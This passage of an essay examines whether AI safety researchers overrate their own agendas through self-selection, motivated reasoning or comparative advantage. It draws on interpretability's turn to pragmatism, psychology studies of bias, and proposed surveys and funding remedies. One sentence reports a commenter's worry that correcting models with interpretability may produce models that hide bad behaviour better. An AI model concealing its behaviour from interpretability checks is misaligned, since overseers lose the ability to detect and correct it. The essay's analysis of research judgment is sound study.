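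A commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible, because no person could hold in mind everything a large model has learned, and that anyone who settles for less is already being pragmatic. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Another commenter worried that using interpretability to catch and correct bad behaviour may produce models that hide it better, and thought that deeper understanding might keep working for longer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each right about something and each miss something. Little of this disagreement is about how autoencoders performed, so people who accept the same bad results can still draw different conclusions about the agenda.

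Others thought the change came too late. One long-standing critic, who had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's reverence for the field's founders. Another researcher thought interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its talented people could have done instead, and wished they had become pragmatic sooner. These critics doubted the programme before it disappointed its supporters. But most ambitious programmes fail, so someone who doubts most of them will often be right. The critics' early doubts don't show that they could have picked out the programmes that would succeed.

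### Other researchers who changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, spent years on the mathematical theory of how to align very capable AI. In 2020 its leaders said the main research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

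MIRI gave up the research it was known for, which we would not expect if motivated reasoning were strong. But it kept the belief behind that research, that alignment is extremely difficult, and this belief became the main argument for its new activities. MIRI also had a low opinion of most other groups' agendas. The gap between its ratings of its own research and others' closed if it lowered only its own rating to match, but may have barely changed if it became more pessimistic about all alignment research at once.

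Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement, also wrote that much of the "old guard", including MIRI, seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level. He thinks they gave up too soon but at least knew what they were giving up. He fears that younger researchers will abandon the goal without having aimed at it.

Nick Cammarata has changed his mind about interpretability twice. He helped develop the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and in 2023, at OpenAI, he ran a project that could interpret only about 2% of the neurons in an early language model. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he left interpretability pessimistic about its future. He later returned to it at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in October 2026 published an essay arguing that he and most of the field had misread the evidence.

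thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's description of what happened when he went back to the famous cat-and-car neuron. He had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times. This time he spent a few seconds wondering what they might have in common, and saw that they all contained a V shape. He now thinks that most neurons have one main job, with offshoots that grow from it during training. One neuron, for example, first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

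Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the early model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that his preliminary estimate for a much newer model is near 90%. thezvi cautions that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that the result doesn't much change the outlook for interpretability.

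Both men have something at stake. Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, and its business depends on people being able to understand neural networks. Nanda has publicly led a move away from that goal and would have to explain his decision if it were achieved soon afterwards. People who leave an agenda can be as motivated to defend that choice as people who stay. Cammarata's history is some evidence of good faith, since his pessimism in 2023 implied that his work had achieved little, and his later optimism required him to disown a theory he had helped create.

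### When persistence pays off

If Cammarata is right, he dropped the study of individual neurons because his tools were poor, and the researchers who moved on to autoencoders were trying to solve a problem that mostly did not exist. Researchers who respond quickly to disappointing results can therefore end up with less accurate beliefs than stubborn colleagues. A much larger example is neural networks themselves, which a small group, including Geoffrey Hinton, kept working on through long periods when most of the field had lost interest.

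Ambitious interpretability may be a smaller example of an agenda that improved after researchers stayed with it. Gao points to a well-known 2022 study of how a model performs one simple language task. Its explanation used more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and still left out large parts of the model. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because his team trained special models that were easier to interpret, while the 2022 study used an existing model. Still, a researcher who left in 2023 would have missed this improvement.

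Persistence after bad results is weak evidence of motivated reasoning unless we know what the researcher expected. Gao says that full understanding may not be possible, and defends his work as a large bet with a large payoff. A researcher who gave an agenda a 10% chance of success may have planned to carry on after a failure. It would be more suspicious if she had promised results within two years, didn't get them, and was still as confident as before.

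### Reversals that nobody writes about

We can't tell from a handful of public reversals how often researchers change their minds. Suppose 100 researchers get disappointing results, 40 of them lose faith and leave, and one in ten of those writes about it. We would read four accounts, the same number as if only four had lost faith and all of them had written. Most people who leave an agenda start publishing on something else. The critic who called the failure of ambitious interpretability foreseeable also thanked Nanda for explaining his change of course, because most people change course without explaining it.

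Researchers who write publicly about dropping an agenda are probably unusual. An established team at a large company can admit a mistake and gain a reputation for honesty, while a doctoral student who announces that her thesis topic failed may find it harder to get a job. Public accounts also come disproportionately from people who have a better approach to move to, since an essay about leaving one approach makes a good introduction to the next. Researchers who lost faith but stayed because they needed the salary have the least reason to write. In a survey, they might rate their agenda low, or they might hide their doubts.

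Researchers can also reverse their views because prevailing opinion or financial incentives have changed. Before the DeepMind team announced its broader change, several groups had published poor results for autoencoders. Potts (2025) observed in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Agreeing with the sceptics may have taken less courage by then than it would have in early 2024. The team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and notes that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. That answers the charge about Google, but it also means the team was moving towards a view that respected colleagues already held.

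The influence of funding is harder to assess, because a researcher who moves from theory to practical testing may be following the evidence or the salaries, and could publish the same reasons either way. In a 2026 discussion, one researcher complained that jobs and grants favour modest projects over ambitious ones. A grantmaker replied that their organisation had awarded around $40 million in about a year to ambitious mathematical work on safety. Others pointed out that jobs at AI companies still pull people towards problems that matter to those companies now.

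## How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher's published reasons for staying on an agenda, or leaving it, usually fit more than one explanation. The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about when she came to rate the agenda highly and what would make her stop. Testing these predictions would require following the same people from before they join an agenda until after they leave it. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if it were the only one that applied.

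| | Self-selection | Motivated reasoning | Comparative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | She already gives the agenda a higher field rating than others | No gap yet | No gap in field ratings, but a high personal rating if she already has the skills |
| After entry | Her field rating holds steady or falls on average | Her field rating holds steady or rises | Her personal rating rises as she gains skill, and her field rating holds steady |
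| After bad results | Her field rating falls as far as her earlier beliefs imply | Her field rating falls too little or not at all | Both ratings fall, because her skill now achieves less |
| After leaving | Her field rating had usually fallen before she left | Her field rating falls once she has nothing to protect | Her field rating need not change |
| Advice to an able newcomer without her skills | Join | Join | No special reason to join |

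The newcomer test can identify comparative advantage, but it cannot distinguish self-selection from motivated reasoning, because in both cases the researcher believes her agenda is best for the field.

Ratings after leaving are hard to interpret when people left by choice, because they then have a new decision to defend. It would be better to study researchers who had to leave for reasons unrelated to the agenda, for instance because their group's main donor went bankrupt. If their field ratings fell over the next year without any bad news about the agenda, they had probably been protecting it. (They might also just be hearing fewer arguments in its favour.)

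### Why a rising rating isn't proof of bias

The explanations differ most in what they predict about researchers' ratings after they join an agenda. If selection is the whole explanation, average ratings should fall as evidence comes in, because of the winner's curse, or hold steady if newcomers allowed for it when they joined. If newcomers are defending their choice, their ratings should hold steady or rise. A fall is therefore evidence against strong motivated reasoning, and a rise is evidence that something besides selection is affecting ratings. A steady average is little help, because it fits both newcomers who allowed for the winner's curse and newcomers who overestimated their agenda and won't admit it.

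Researchers may rate their agenda more highly after joining it because they have learned more about it. After a year in a group working on debate, a researcher has seen unpublished results and heard answers to objections that still trouble outsiders, so she may have good reason to rate debate more highly than she did before.

A researcher who reasons well can't expect her rating to rise. Suppose she thinks debate is 70% likely to be sound, and she is about to run an experiment that she thinks has an 80% chance of succeeding if debate is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should be 86% confident after a success and 40% confident after a failure. She gives success a 65% chance, so her expected confidence after the experiment is 65% of 86 plus 35% of 40, or about 70%, the same as before.

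If newcomers' beliefs are accurate on average, their good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out across many agendas and several years, so learning alone would be a poor explanation for a steady rise in their average rating. On a single agenda in a single year, however, everyone may hear the same good news, and all their ratings can rise without bias. Ratings could also rise if newcomers started out too cautious.

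The same calculation can test how a researcher responds to bad news, whatever she believed beforehand. If she writes down her 70%, 80% and 30% before the experiment, anyone can work out that a failure should take her to 40%. If she then reports 60%, she needs to explain the 20-point difference. She may say that the experiment had a fault. Reviewers who don't know whether the experiment succeeded could judge from a description how serious the fault is.

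### Applicants who just missed a place

A training programme that assigns people to agendas could measure how much of the gap exists before entry by asking all applicants to rate every agenda before it makes any offers. It could then ask them again a year later. If a debate mentor has four places, the applicants ranked fourth and fifth are probably very similar, but only the fourth gets a place. By comparing such pairs across many mentors, the programme could estimate how joining an agenda changes people's ratings.

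Here is how the results might look, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before placement | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, rated by applicants who narrowly got a place | 70 | 80 |
| Debate, rated by applicants who narrowly missed | 70 | 71 |
| Other agendas, rated by both groups | 55 | 55 |

Both groups started with a 15-point gap, which joining can't have caused. Debate's rating then rose by ten points among those who joined and by one among those who didn't. The one-point rise presumably reflects news that reached everybody, so the other nine points came from joining. Applicants may have overestimated the agenda they applied for, so the initial 15-point gap isn't necessarily accurate.

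The comparison must include only people who asked to work on debate. If the programme compared the people it placed with everyone else who had rated debate 70, it would repeat the mistake that Izuma and Murayama simulated. People who rated debate 70 and then applied to work on it probably liked it more than people who gave it the same rating and applied elsewhere.

The nine points still have to be divided between learning and motivated reasoning. To separate the two, the programme could give the applicants it narrowly rejected the information that the accepted applicants picked up during the year. That information should cover every experiment the debate group ran, including the failures, because the group might make a flattering selection. If the rejected applicants then raised their rating from 71 to 76, information would account for five of the nine points, and the other four might be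 due to motivated reasoning.

The estimate of four points could be too high or too low. Some of what researchers learn, such as a sense of which difficulties are temporary, is hard to put in a file, and this would make motivated reasoning look larger than it is. But a group that avoids discouraging experiments will have an encouraging file. Outsiders who read it would also rate debate more highly, so an effect of motivated reasoning would look like learning.

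The rejected applicants are also an imperfect comparison. Some may think less of debate because they were rejected, as the students in Lyubomirsky and Ross's study did with colleges that turned them down, and their disappointment would then explain part of the nine points. Others will join a different agenda and then have a reason to favour it. It would help to analyse them separately from those who joined no agenda.

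The study would also have to be fairly large. If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, it would need about 44 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference, and about 220 in each group to detect the remaining four points. A single mentor takes only a few people, so the programme would have to pool participants from many mentors and probably several years.

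MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, already collects some of the data this study needs. For the cohort starting in January 2027, applicants ranked the research streams they wanted to join, most of which were built around a mentor's agenda. Mentors ranked the applicants, and MATS used both rankings to decide on offers. MATS could therefore identify applicants who narrowly missed a place on an agenda they had asked for.

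An applicant's ranking of streams doesn't show how highly she rates each field, though, because she may put a stream first for its famous mentor or because she thinks she has a good chance of getting in. MATS also encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again, so some of the comparison group would join a stream later. Fellows also keep choosing after they arrive. In the stream run by Anthropic's mentors, MATS has them hear pitches for various projects and considers their interests when matching them, so the programme would need another round of ratings just before that choice.

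MATS doesn't appear to publish any ratings of agendas, from before or after placement. When it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, it gave participants' average rating of the programme as 9.4 out of 10, but that doesn't measure whether they came to think more highly of the agendas they worked on. MATS could easily add a page of agenda ratings to its application form, but applicants would have to trust that mentors wouldn't see their answers. Otherwise many would give the highest rating to the agenda they were applying for.

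### What a survey should ask

A survey of working researchers would be quicker. It couldn't show what caused the own-agenda gap, but it could establish how large the gap is. It should include at least these questions:

- *Own agenda.* What share of your research time do you spend on each of these agendas?
- *Field rating, for every agenda.* If 20 more trained researchers worked on this agenda for five years, how much would they reduce the risk from AI?
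- *Personal rating.* How much good will you do on your main agenda over the next five years, compared with your next best option?
- *Familiarity, for every agenda.* How well do you know the work?

Asking for shares of time means people with several interests don't have to pick one agenda. The field question specifies who would do the work and how much extra effort there would be, so respondents are less likely to answer about themselves or about the agenda's overall importance. Placing the personal question next to it makes the difference between the two questions obvious.

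Every respondent should rate every agenda. In the IAPS survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents assessed only about five sub-areas each on average. The list would therefore have to be much shorter than that survey's, perhaps a dozen broad agendas. Some respondents would know little about some of them, but analysts could use the familiarity question to check whether the gap shrinks among people who know the alternatives well.

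Researchers may also rate their own agenda above others because it really is better, so analysts should compare debate researchers' ratings of debate with other people's, after adjusting for how generous each rater is. If debate researchers give debate 80 and equally generous researchers on other agendas give it 74, the six-point difference reflects who is rating debate rather than how good it is. The survey organisers would also need to protect the anonymity of people on small agendas, whose colleagues could identify them from their answers.

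### Why asking researchers about their motives doesn't settle it

Asking researchers whether they are biased is unreliable because people are poor at noticing their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words like "tendency". The biases included liking something more after choosing it and letting self-interest affect one's view of the common good. On a nine-point scale of how strongly people show these tendencies, the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Thirty students in a later class also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, though by a smaller margin.

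Telling people about a bias doesn't make most of them see it in themselves. Pronin's team asked 91 students to compare themselves with other students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves as better than average overall. The students then read that most people do this, and considered how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them were no doubt right, but an investigator couldn't have told which from their answers.

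Another of the team's experiments resembles the situation of a researcher judging a benchmark. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the one who had supposedly done well considered the test more valid. Those students then saw both sets of answers. They thought their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). The experiment was small, and a similar question about "self-protective" tendencies produced no reliable difference.

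The basic finding has replicated well. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated two of the original studies with 969 people, who again considered themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. One explanation is that people judge others by what they do but themselves by what they remember thinking. A debate researcher would then remember arguments for debate, but not whether she had looked less hard for arguments against it.

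Knowing a lot about bias may not help researchers recognize their own. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, gave 1,014 people everyday situations in which an existing opinion might affect a judgment, such as a professor evaluating a job candidate she likes. People who predicted someone else's reaction expected more bias than people who predicted their own, and the difference was larger among those who most strongly believed that such bias is common. The difference faded when people judged themselves and others side by side. A survey could therefore ask a researcher to predict how she and a colleague on another agenda would each respond if their own main experiment failed.

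In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues found that even people who recognised that a method was biased tended to consider the judgments they made with it objective. In two of their experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, 74 students and 85 other adults rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings. Half of the participants were told to look at the artist's name, which could obviously affect their opinion.

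Asking researchers about their motives may reveal motivated reasoning when the motive is moral. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people sometimes hold a belief because they think it is morally good, admit that they lack evidence for it and see nothing wrong with that. A researcher who thinks she owes it to her colleagues to keep believing in their agenda might therefore say so if asked. She is less likely to notice or admit that she is protecting her career.

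#### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Researchers can usually explain why they chose their agenda, but a convincing explanation may not be the real one. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 trials, and in at most 26% if we include switches they reported afterwards. In the other trials, they generally gave reasons, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those given for real choices. Johansson's team called the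 effect *choice blindness*.

This also happens with opinions people might be expected to know well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked them to explain their answers. For example, someone who had opposed government surveillance of email would now appear to support it. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer. People with extreme opinions noticed more often, but still missed about a third of the reversals.

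But many people may notice these switches without mentioning them. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer-based versions with 64 people and afterwards asked them to identify the switched pictures. They identified about 65% of the switches they hadn't reported at the time, with rates of 83% for colour photographs and 29% for black-and-white faces like those in the original study. Their pupils had also widened at unreported switches, which suggests surprise. Some had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the switch was part of the experiment.

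This weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it does less to restore confidence in their explanations. Eight of the ten people who never reported a switch in the colour-photograph experiment said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. So people could readily justify a choice they hadn't made, whether or not they noticed the switch. A debate researcher won't forget which agenda she joined, but she may sincerely say the arguments convinced her when the deciding factor was that the group had an opening.

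An application or email she wrote at the time would be better evidence. It might show that she already believed in debate, or that she was equally keen on three other agendas. Applications are biased too, since people write them to impress a mentor, but she can't have adjusted hers to fit the career that followed.

### What a funder can do in the meantime

Funders have to make decisions before anybody completes a placement study. They can discount a researcher's field rating without knowing whether she is biased, because selection alone justifies a discount unless she has already applied one. The cause still affects how large the discount should be.

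Suppose a debate researcher rates debate at 80 and other agendas at 55, like the people who got a place in the example. If half of the 15-point lead that debate had before she joined was error, as it was for the researcher choosing among ten agendas, the funder should subtract 7.5 points for selection. If the nine points that followed placement came entirely from learning, the funder should keep them and rate debate at 72.5. If they came entirely from motivated reasoning, the funder should subtract them too and rate debate at 63.5. A rival agenda that the funder rates at 68 would lose the money to debate in the first case and win it in the second. These figures are rough, because what she learned after joining may already have corrected some of the original error.

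The cause also affects which remedy will work. Averaging independent ratings reduces random error, so with four raters a typical error of ten points falls to five. But if motivated reasoning adds nine points to each rating because all four raters work on debate, their average will also be nine points too high, and the funder will need raters without the same stake.

Outside raters help with both problems, but they know less and can undervalue work they haven't seen. The funder shouldn't choose only people who considered debate and turned it down, since they probably underestimated it. Researchers from neighbouring fields who never faced the choice would be better. They should see the group's full results and be able to question its members, then give their ratings privately. This takes much longer than reading a proposal, so it makes most sense for large grants.

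A stopping rule written in advance is cheaper. The researcher and the funder agree which results would end or shrink the project before either knows what the results will be. Suppose a project faces three independent tests, and a sound agenda passes each one 75% of the time while an unsound one passes 25% of the time. The funder could require at least two passes, or stop only after three failures:

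| Rule | Sound agendas stopped | Unsound agendas continued |
|---|---|---|
| Continue after at least two passes | 16% | 16% |
| Stop only after three failures | 2% | 58% |

The lenient rule may suit a neglected agenda with a very large possible benefit, because stopping too early would be the worse mistake. The strict rule makes more sense if many other projects could use the money.

Stopping rules are most useful against motivated reasoning, because a researcher has to say what would count as failure before she has a failure to explain away. They do little about a rating that is inflated at the start, and a researcher who updates well would often stop without a rule. A motivated researcher could still propose tests that her method is almost certain to pass, so outsiders should help choose them. The funder should also control any changes to the rule, since she could find reasons to change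 it just as she could explain away a bad result. If a test turns out to be faulty, reviewers who don't know the result can decide whether to repeat it.

If a funder can afford only one of these remedies and the cause is still unknown, well-informed outside raters are the safer choice because they reduce errors from both selection and motivated reasoning. For small grants, a stopping rule may be the only practical remedy. When they agree on the rule, the funder can also ask the researcher for her probabilities, then check after each test whether her rating has moved as far as those probabilities imply.
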